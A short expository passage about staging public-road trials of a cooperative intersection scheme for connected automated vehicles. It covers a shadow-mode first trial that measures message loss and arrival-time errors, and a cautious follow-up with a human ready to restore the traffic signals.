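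In a first trial of a cooperative scheme on a public road, vehicles could keep obeying the traffic lights. The coordinator would receive messages from the vehicles and calculate passing orders, but no vehicle would follow them. Engineers could measure lost messages, errors in predicted arrival times and how often the coordinator failed to find a safe plan. They would still not know how people respond when a CAV crosses in front of them without a green light, so the next trial would need low speeds, light traffic and someone ready to switch the signals back on.
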